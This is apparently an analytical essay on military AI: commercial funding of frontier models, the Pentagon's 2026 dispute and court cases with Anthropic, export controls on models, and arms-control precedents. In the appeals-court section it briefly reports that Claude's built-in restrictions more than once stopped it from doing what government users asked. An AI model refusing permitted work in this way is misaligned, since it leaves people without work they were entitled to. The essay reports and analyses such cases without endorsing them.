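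A recursion could make a short lead very valuable. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has talked about AI doing ten years of research in a year, or even a month. A six-month lead would then equal five years of research at the old pace, or sixty years at the faster rate. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a country with such a lead could invent new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and perhaps even defences that would make a rival's nuclear missiles useless.

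In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country would gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion, in which AI does AI research without people, could widen a gap of months. Neither side can settle the question from the size of today's gap, because the answer depends on how fast research would go without people.

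A state must also manufacture a weapon and train people to use it, and AI may not speed up those steps as much as it speeds up research. Only the United States had the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, but it did not get its way with the Soviet Union, partly because it had few bombs at first. Cyberattacks are the most worrying exception because they need no factories.

If superintelligence did turn out to be all or nothing, governments would have a far stronger reason to withhold chips than they have now. They would also be more likely to succeed than with drone software, as long as building superintelligence required the world's largest computing clusters. An algorithm that needed much less computing would remove that advantage, and the same AI systems might produce one.

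## How commercial firms set the pace of military AI

Companies own most of the world's large AI computing clusters, and they built them mainly for civilian customers. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital projects, such as data centres, in the third quarter of 2026. That was 84 per cent more than a year earlier, and about $2.3 billion a day. The Pentagon requested $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control in 2027, an amount the four companies would spend in less than four weeks at that rate.

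### Private money and defence money

| What the money is for | Billions of dollars | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft (forecast) | 720–740 | 2026 |
| Private investment in American AI companies | 285.9 | 2025 |
| Private investment in Chinese AI companies | 12.4 | 2025 |
| Pentagon request for AI and joint command and control | 58.5 | 2027 fiscal year |
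| US government contracts and grants for AI, all agencies | 5.9 | 2024 |

The investment and contract figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The rows measure different things, and some of the money appears twice because AI companies spend much of their investors' money on renting the cloud providers' computers. Amazon's capital spending also covers warehouses. The government figure is probably too low, since public contract records leave out classified work and often miss software inside weapons. Those records show $4.6 billion of AI contracts across all agencies in twelve years, while Bloomberg found about $5 billion of AI research in the defence budget for 2020 alone. But even if the true government figure for 2024 were ten times as high, it would be only a fifth of what private investors put into American AI companies the next year.

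In addition, $46 billion of the Pentagon's figure depends on the spending package that Congress seems unlikely to pass. The four companies spend as much as the remaining $12.5 billion in five and a half days.

### How civilian customers pay for military models

Training a model costs the same whether its developer sells it to one customer or a million. A military that buys access therefore shares that cost with the model's other customers. By 2025, 70 per cent of organisations surveyed for the AI Index used generative AI in at least one part of their business. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) links that demand to the growth of both companies' cloud businesses, which sell the computing that AI needs.

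The Pentagon is a small customer for the leading AI companies. In June 2025 it awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it awarded contracts of the same size to Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Oninvest's *Who will be out of work* gives annual revenues of about $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion for Anthropic in spring 2026. Even if the Pentagon paid the full $200 million in a single year, that would be only about 1 per cent of either company's revenue. If a model cost $5 billion to develop and customers covered that cost in proportion to their spending, the Pentagon would contribute about $50 million and other customers would pay the rest.

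Companies can also outbid governments for people. In July 2025 Google hired key staff from Windsurf, a start-up that makes AI coding tools, and agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license some of its technology. That is more than the $2.2 billion the Pentagon has requested for AI research in 2027. Under Hegseth's January strategy, the department is to use special hiring and pay rules for AI specialists, but a government cannot come close to these sums. The government's Tech Force programme, which recruits technologists, had hired roughly 200 people, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*.

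Buying from companies also ties the military to their release schedules. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, a Pentagon official told The New York Times that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Hegseth allows 30 days. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* says that certifying a supplier and its model can take more than a year. Both could be true, because a new version of an approved product needs much less paperwork than a new supplier. The official did not say what "integrated" meant, and offering a chatbot to office staff in four days is far easier than putting one into a targeting system.

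Defence ministries have little control over whether the technology behind military AI improves. A company that trains a model to write better software for banks will probably also make it better at finding security flaws. A ministry can refuse to buy that model, but that would not stop the company from building it or another military from using it. Even if every defence ministry cancelled its AI budget, Google would still have reason to improve its models for its hundreds of millions of users, and a government that later changed its mind could buy a better model than the one it had turned down.

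The market can slow military AI as well as speed it up. Microsoft cut its spending forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies delivered computing capacity late. If civilian demand collapsed, the Pentagon would have to pay much more of the cost of frontier models or accept slower progress.

### Why missile makers are different

Only governments buy Patriot interceptors, so the manufacturer will not build a bigger factory unless a government commits to buying what it produces. The Pentagon wants $7.0 billion to buy 1,636 of the newest Patriot missiles, and it has negotiated long-term agreements to give munitions makers what it calls "the assurance needed to scale production". Google built its data centres without needing such a commitment from the military.

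Governments sometimes have to pay for competition between suppliers. Two American shipyards each build different parts of the Virginia-class attack submarine, and the Pentagon has requested $1.4 billion for one year of a plan to enable each yard to build most of the parts itself. AI companies already compete for civilian customers, so the Pentagon benefits from that competition without paying for a second supplier.

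The state has even more control over nuclear weapons. In its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026), the Department of War requested $71.4 billion for nuclear forces, including $16.2 billion for the Columbia-class missile submarine and its suppliers. If Congress refused the money, nobody else would finish the submarine. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the Pentagon also proposed to reduce or end funding for programmes such as the Black Hawk and Chinook helicopters. Losing those orders would probably slow work on the helicopters a great deal, even though both have foreign buyers. But OpenAI and Google would keep improving their models even if the Pentagon stopped buying them.

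The missile maker Raytheon depends heavily on military orders, but an AI company that earns about 1 per cent of its revenue from the Pentagon can afford to lose them. Hegseth missed this difference when he compared AI companies with Raytheon, which does not tell the military how to use its missiles.

### Google, Maven and the change in company policy

Google had relatively little money at stake in Project Maven. The head of its cloud business told staff that the contract was worth $9 million. That was less than 0.01 per cent of Google's 2018 revenue, although leaked emails suggested that managers hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year. In spring 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." About a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year.

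Google also published AI principles, in which it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. It said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. Its London laboratory, DeepMind, went further. Horowitz's 2018 article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, names DeepMind as a company that actively rejected work with militaries.

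Maven continued without Google, and Palantir eventually built the project's main product. The protest changed Google's conduct but did not deprive the Pentagon of image recognition, because other companies could supply it.

Most of the leading companies have since relaxed their rules. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy, and by December it was working with the weapons company Anduril on defences against drones. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors in November 2024. Google dropped its promise about weapons and surveillance in February 2025, in a blog post that cited "global competition" for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. States in a security dilemma reason the same way, but commercial motives probably mattered too, since Google's rivals were already selling to the Pentagon.

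Employees also seem to have lost some influence. In 2024 Google fired dozens of workers after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. DeepMind, which once refused military work, now leads development of Gemini, the model that the Pentagon integrated in four days.

Meta's experience shows that a company can do little to enforce its rules once it has published a model. Its licence for Llama prohibited military use, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a military chatbot on an early version. Meta called the use unauthorised but had no way to take the model back.

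The Pentagon's January strategy requires every new contract for AI services to allow "any lawful use" of the product. The law firm Holland & Knight, in its guide for contractors, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, expects this to conflict with the safeguards and usage rules that companies apply to ordinary customers. Some companies may need one product for the military and another for everyone else. Anthropic, which kept two restrictions on military use, lost most of its Pentagon business.

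### GenAI.mil

The most visible result of these changes is GenAI.mil, a website where military and civilian staff can use commercial language models. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 with a government version of Gemini. Hegseth's January strategy made it one of the department's seven leading AI projects, meant to serve about three million people on networks at several classification levels.

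More suppliers soon followed. At Musk's SpaceX, Hegseth announced a plan to bring Grok, from Musk's xAI, onto both classified and unclassified networks (Annett and Giordano, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, 2026). OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil. By August, officials said that other frontier models had replaced Claude in nearly all the military systems that had used it.

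Having several suppliers lets the Pentagon switch between them, so any one company's refusal has less effect. It also means that staff get whatever the civilian market has produced. A supply officer who uses Gemini to summarise a contract needs much the same abilities as any office worker, but few civilian customers would pay for the abilities an analyst needs to choose between two possible missile launchers.

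### China's companies and its military

China's AI developers also earn their money from ordinary customers. The Cipher Brief, in an opinion article, objects to the idea that the Chinese state directs them as a single programme:

- ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has more than 100 million daily users and competes for the domestic consumer market.
- Zhipu earns over 60 per cent of its revenue from installing AI for businesses.
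- MiniMax gets roughly 70 per cent of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad.
- Alibaba publishes its Qwen models to attract customers to its cloud service.

DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, publishes its models partly to attract researchers. These motives would exist without the Chinese military.

But state money plays a larger part in China than in the United States. China's $12.4 billion of private AI investment in 2025 was less than a twentieth of the American total, but that figure leaves out government guidance funds, which invest in companies both to make a profit and to serve state priorities. Researchers estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Private investors put $131.8 billion into Chinese AI between 2013 and 2025. The totals aren't strictly comparable because the periods differ, but the state was clearly one of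 the industry's main investors. Stanford HAI counts 85 AI supercomputers in China that the state owns or shares with companies, about twice as many as in North America. The claim that firms drive progress is therefore weaker for China, where some firms depend on government capital and computers.

*Military-civil fusion* is the Chinese policy of making civilian and military research, factories and skilled people serve each other's needs. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and in 2017 took charge of a commission to carry it out. It aims partly to let private companies compete for defence work that state-owned ones used to dominate. American officials often treat the policy as proof that any Chinese technology company works for the army. Contracts are better evidence of what Beijing has achieved than the policy, which shows what it wants.

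State-owned firms are still central suppliers in the Chinese military contract notices that CSET studied, but most suppliers that won at least two contracts reported no state ownership, and many of these were young companies. This suggests a broad market led by a few large state-owned firms. The findings don't show that China's best-known AI laboratories are major military suppliers.

In October 2025, Reuters reported that it had seen a dozen tenders from Chinese military bodies that year mentioning DeepSeek, and only one mentioning Qwen. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had also unveiled a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's technology. American officials accuse DeepSeek of willingly helping the military. The tenders are weak evidence of this, because any contractor can download and install DeepSeek's model without the company's help. They are much better evidence that an army can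 adopt a model published for commercial reasons at almost no cost.

Drone makers are a similar case. State-owned companies build China's large armed drones, including the Wing Loong and the CH-4. The private company DJI dominates the world market for small camera drones, which it sells to photographers and farmers. Both sides in the war in Ukraine used these drones to find targets and drop grenades. DJI opposed this and suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but soldiers kept getting its drones through other buyers. The Pentagon has listed DJI as a Chinese military company since 2022, which DJI disputes. Whatever its links to the Chinese military, DJI made cheap aerial reconnaissance available to armies by making drones for civilians.

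### What the market does not supply

Companies now pay for most of the progress in AI, but they built on early research, much of which governments funded when AI had few customers. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held races for driverless vehicles in 2004 and 2005, and Google later hired several of the leading engineers to start its own driverless-car project. Public grants still train many of the researchers whom companies hire. In 2024 the US government awarded $5.1 billion in AI grants, nearly four-fifths of it through the National Science Foundation and the health department. The Pentagon gave only about 2 per cent of the grants, but it accounted for 74 per cent of the spending on AI contracts. Together, the grants and contracts came to about 5 per cent of private investment in American AI that year.

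Armed forces also hold data that companies cannot collect. Hegseth's strategy lists four American advantages in AI: computing power, better models, capital markets and operational data. The first three belong largely to private companies and their investors, but the military holds the operational data, which includes records of what enemy radars, vehicles and ships look like to its sensors. Separate offices keep much of this data and are reluctant to share it. Under the strategy, an office that refuses a request from a cleared user must justify the refusal to the Pentagon's technology chief within seven days.

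Most of the remaining work is integration, which means connecting a model to sensors, weapons and secure networks and testing that the system works as a whole. Apart from computing infrastructure, the largest AI item in the Pentagon's 2027 request is $6.8 billion for putting AI into its equipment and daily work, about three times what it requested for AI research. At least another $1.5 billion would widen access to the Maven Smart System. Companies do much of this work too, but the government is the customer and decides how fast it goes.

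Even with the AI Arsenal programme of government-owned data centres, the Pentagon would depend on the market, because it would need to buy most of the chips from companies whose largest customers are civilian. The department wants the programme partly because it considers its current, separately bought chip clusters inefficient and too expensive to sustain. FedScoop describes a $29.5 billion spending plan for the programme, which is less than the four big companies' capital spending over two weeks.

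Swarms of attack drones depend on government money far more than language models do. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail 55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), service members are working directly with companies to test software that coordinates many machines. Farmers and delivery companies may want some of the same software, but they don't need it to work under jamming and enemy fire. Of the $54.6 billion requested for this work, only $1 billion is in the Pentagon's regular budget. Without the rest, companies would probably develop military swarms much more slowly, while Gemini and ChatGPT kept improving at the same rate.

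## How far governments control the firms and their models

Companies pay for most of the progress in AI, but governments can stop buying from them or forbid them to sell. In 2026 the American government did both to Anthropic, which raises the question of whether a state monopoly on AI, absent until now, is beginning to form. In 1946 a single law established the nuclear monopoly, setting out who could hold fissile material, what they could do with it and who could make more. With AI, a government can separately control *access* (who may use a model), *use* (what they may do with it) and *development* (whether anyone else can build a similar one).

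### Two limits in a contract

The Anthropic dispute began over how the government could use the company's model, Claude. American intelligence and defence agencies started using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military's terms were looser than an ordinary customer's. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

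Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits, because it couldn't see what military users asked Claude to do and couldn't switch the model off once it was running on a classified network. The Pentagon didn't treat the limits as a danger at first. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's website for language models, and the Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January memorandum then required similar wording in new AI contracts. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, officials told The New York Times that Anthropic had started with 25 pages of restrictions. The company gave up all but the two limits.

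Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in emails to the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without supervision. He also thought surveillance law did not account for AI. For example, an agency may lawfully hold millions of records about Americans, but until recently it had too few staff to read them all.

The January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro added to the distrust. Afterward, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote that this made officials doubt whether the company would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to how the military had used Claude.

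On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private companies' output for national defence. He was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

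Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, though the Pentagon itself would keep using Claude for up to six months. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

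The government also gave conflicting accounts of what the ban covered. Hegseth's announcement applied it to all commercial activity, but the Justice Department told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon. They could even use it to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. In mid-July the Air Force nevertheless ordered contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September, but within a month it told them to "stand by". A Pentagon official called the delay temporary, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department was about to move its own classified work off Claude.

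### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and a different court reviewed each designation.

| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk covered** | An adversary sabotages or subverts a national security system | "Any person" manipulates a product so as to deny its function |
| **Court** | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
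| **Ruling** | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. The government's case relied on a four-page memorandum by Michael, who had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. Lin found no evidence of this. A deployed model does not change, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case depended on whether it trusted the company. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

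The appeals court had signalled a different view in April, when it refused to suspend the second designation during the case. It weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing military technology in wartime (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao said of Claude, "This is a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

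Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the September opinion. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law did not require bad intentions. He answered the point that a deployed model does not change by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber".

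The government's best technical argument is that a military that updates its models every few months depends on its supplier's choices, even if the supplier cannot access the version already running. The court also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

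Democratic accountability also gives the government a strong argument. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, but they have no say over a company's terms of service. Michael said Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call the company during an operation to ask for an exception to a limit. An officer with minutes to act could reasonably refuse to work that way.

Anthropic's best reply is that it never asked the Pentagon to keep buying Claude. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers, and Lin agreed that the department could choose any supplier it liked. Refusing to sell a product for a use its maker considers unsafe is also very different from sabotaging it. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked. She warned that Anthropic's replacement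 would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

The courts also disagreed about Hegseth's motives. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation. The February deadline supports his conclusion, since it concerned only that term. But Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among its reasons. Hegseth's order to contractors went much further than the Pentagon needed to protect its own systems, which supports Lin's finding that Hegseth wanted to make an example of Anthropic.

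Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November.

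The Pentagon is no longer bound by Anthropic's limits, whatever the court decides, because it now buys from companies that do not impose them. But its pressure on Anthropic did not give it control over what the company builds. Anthropic announced Mythos five weeks after the designation, and by 17 April senior White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to work together on it.

### Who may use the newest models

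Mythos also changed the administration's policy on access. In May Trump scrapped a draft executive order that would have made AI companies submit models for a safety review of up to 90 days, after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and others persuaded him that the order would help Chinese competitors. In June he signed a milder order. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and says that the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

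On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Foreign citizens lost access, including some of the engineers who had developed Mythos. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which may be why the ban applied to Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, and the government gave no public explanation for lifting the ban. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice, regardless of the order's wording.

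By August the policy was firmer. Administration officials told executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers that the government would review new models. It wanted to be sure nobody could use them to make biological weapons, or to break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons.

Comparing the delays that worry Sacks with the American lead over China overstates their military effect. If the lead is about six months, a 90-day review would take up half of it and a 30-day review a sixth, while the June withdrawal took up about a tenth of that lead. But the developer can keep improving a model while a review delays its public release. The government could also use the model during the review, in which case its own agencies would lose no time. Companies would lose sales, and ordinary businesses would have to wait for a tool that might have repaired their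 software.

The review's larger gap is that it exempts open models. One executive told The New York Times that this made no sense because such models can be just as dangerous. Many come from Chinese companies, which Washington cannot order to submit their models. But officials could review an American company's open model before its release. After that, the company could not recall the copies people had downloaded.

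Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, criticised the government for loosening chip controls on China while applying its first export controls on an AI model to an American company, Anthropic. He has a point about priorities, but the choice of target also reflects whom the government can compel. Anthropic's models run on servers whose operators must obey American law, so the Commerce Department could get results from the company within days, whereas it has spent four years trying to keep chips away from Chinese buyers.

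### A discovery that the government did not own

In December the question became who controls knowledge an AI company has produced. On 2 December the National Security Agency announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). The warnings that week unsettled markets. The companies and the administration then coordinated their public response, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

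In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they had existed all along. The companies said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that they had reported the findings to the government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the results, and kept their methods secret.

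Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) says that the agency wanted the companies to pause the research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with it. The joint statement announced no pause. Officials would not have needed to ask under the 1946 nuclear law, which automatically made discoveries about making a bomb secret. The AI companies are keeping their findings secret partly by choice, and they still own the models that produced them.

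Secrecy could also fail without a leak, because another laboratory with a strong enough model could find the same flaws. The companies acknowledge that "American labs are not the only research labs". Their remedy is to replace the vulnerable cryptography with newer standards that use different mathematics without the same flaws. These standards are called *post-quantum* because cryptographers designed them to resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Helen Toner would call the time before others find the flaws an adaptation buffer. Nobody knows how long it will last, and many organisations will move more slowly than these two companies.

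### China's powers over its laboratories

Beijing has more legal ways than Washington to direct its companies, and fewer institutions can stop it. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation to support the state's intelligence work. Rules from 2021 require makers of network products to report security flaws to the industry ministry within two days. Anthropic and OpenAI had no comparable legal deadline for reporting flaws in their own products.

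China also controls what the public can use. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment before offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion in China. The service's output must also uphold "core socialist values". The rules do not apply to models that a company does not offer to the Chinese public. They mainly serve to censor, and they do not limit a model's military abilities.

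A company that resists the government in China has little protection. In November 2020, financial regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised them. Ant had expected to raise about $35 billion, and trading was due to start in two days. No judge reviewed the decision in public. In the United States, by contrast, Anthropic sued the defence secretary and won one of its two cases while the country was at war.

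These powers also extend to researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal secrets. A travel warning can slow the flow of knowledge abroad, but DeepSeek and other developers were publishing their models at the same time.

Beijing could presumably forbid Chinese firms to publish their models, since it can halt a $35 billion stock listing, but so far it has mostly let them continue. The Chinese government therefore has less control over who uses DeepSeek's models than Washington has over who uses Anthropic's, even though it has more power over the company itself. The Commerce Department could make Anthropic cut off foreigners' access to Claude, but Beijing could not retrieve a DeepSeek model that a foreign army had already downloaded.

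### Where each kind of control stops

A government has the most control over how AI is used when its own agencies are using it. The Pentagon can refuse a supplier's limits, as it did with Anthropic's, or write its own into military orders, but neither restrains China's military. If the Pentagon had agreed in February not to use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, as Anthropic wanted, China's military could still have put a downloaded model into one. Foreign users can also ignore a company's rules, as the Chinese researchers did when they used Claude 3 Haiku for military-linked work.

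Control over access also stops at the border. Washington can order American companies to cut off foreign customers, but some would then turn to Chinese models, a possibility The New York Times has raised for Europe. Washington would lose influence over those customers, and American companies would lose revenue, part of which pays for the next model.

A domestic government monopoly would matter most in development, but neither the American nor the Chinese government has tried to create one. Either could probably make it hard to train a frontier model without permission, because training needs large data centres that are difficult to hide. A law like the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 could bring all of these data centres into public ownership. But that law did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb three years later, and China already has its own AI engineers, models and electricity.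 Chip export controls do affect a rival's development, but so far they have only delayed it.

Restrictions at home can still slow a rival indirectly. If a company keeps a model internal for an extra three months, competitors have less to copy during that time. This works only if the company guards the model well and the rival is behind. If a Chinese laboratory reached the same result independently, an American restriction would no longer delay it.

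## What states have agreed to limit and what can be checked

A government's laws do not bind a foreign army, so limiting a rival's military AI usually requires the rival's consent. Rivals have sometimes agreed to give up other weapons, but those weapons shared a few features that most military AI lacks.

### Germs and lasers

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Germs take days to make anyone ill, drift with the wind and can infect the army that releases them. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it did not want to show poorer countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. The Biological Weapons Convention, which followed in 1972, forbids its members to develop, make or stockpile these weapons. Nearly 190 states have joined.

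The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. US officials suspected a leak from the plant but could not prove it, and Moscow did not admit it until 1992.

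Outsiders learned the scale of the programme mainly from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their old sites in December 1991 and found them abandoned. In the two-state game, he had put *p* close to zero even though the other side had stopped. Without inspections, Moscow did not believe that the United States was keeping its promise.

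The United States did not restart its own programme even after it began to accuse the Soviet Union of cheating. It could tolerate being cheated because it had other ways to deter an attack.

Giving up blinding lasers was a smaller sacrifice, because a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead. By 1995 the Chinese arms maker Norinco was advertising a portable laser that could injure eyes two or three kilometres away, and the US Army was close to buying its own. That October, after the Red Cross had campaigned hard on the cruelty of blinding people for life, states adopted a protocol that bans using lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, or transferring them to anyone. The protocol still allows lasers that measure distance, guide bombs or disable cameras.

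The Pentagon cancelled its laser in the same month. There has been no confirmed battlefield use of weapons that the protocol forbids, although nobody inspects for them. The lack of confirmed use may be due more to the weapons' low value than to the strength of the law.

### Limits that did not last

Submarines were much harder to give up. A 1930 treaty required submarines to put a merchant ship's crew somewhere safe before sinking the ship. To do that, a submarine had to surface, where even a lightly armed ship could sink it. Hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. It then had no other good way to reach Japanese shipping.

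States can also abandon a ban that has worked for decades. Most European states joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and the war in Ukraine had convinced them that they might need mines.

In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Paul Scharre argues that a ban's success depends on how horrible the weapon seems, how useful it seems, and how many states have to cooperate. These cases suggest a fourth factor, whether something else can do the same job. Inspection also matters, but it isn't always necessary, since the laser ban has held without it. It matters most when cheating by one state would badly harm another.

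Military AI as a whole is hard to limit because it is useful, many states have it, and few people are horrified by uses such as planning supply routes. Narrower limits have better prospects. For example, a machine that could launch nuclear weapons by itself would horrify nearly everyone, only nine states could build one, and a country whose missile submarines can survive a surprise attack doesn't need to retaliate within minutes.

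### What Washington and Beijing have said

The United States and China agreed on that narrow limit in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the affirmation. It required no change in American policy, which had included this commitment since 2022. It also does not cover software that detects an attack or recommends a response, so a president could make the decision personally while relying on software for all information about the attack.

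Two years later, Donald Trump and Xi reportedly went further. They met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC about an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing at least two different limits. One is that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by what he called SI, short for "super intelligence". Another is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

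Taken literally, the broader version would cover a ship's automatic defences against missiles. The narrower version covers very little. A human ordered the 2026 campaign against Iran, so the campaign would have met the narrower version even if software had chosen all 13,000 targets without human review. Bessent did not define "involved" or "major". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

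China's published accounts do not mention military decisions. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua's longer report in Chinese, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), adds that Trump wanted more cooperation in areas such as farm products, energy and super intelligence, but does not mention military use either. Xi had already used the phrase about human control at the White House in September, according to Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026).

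In 2024 the US and Chinese governments published the same commitment. In 2026 only the United States has described a military commitment, and it did so in a television interview. China's official account does not mention one, so a Chinese officer reading it would not learn that anything had changed. Official summaries leave things out, however, so the omission does not prove that Bessent was wrong.

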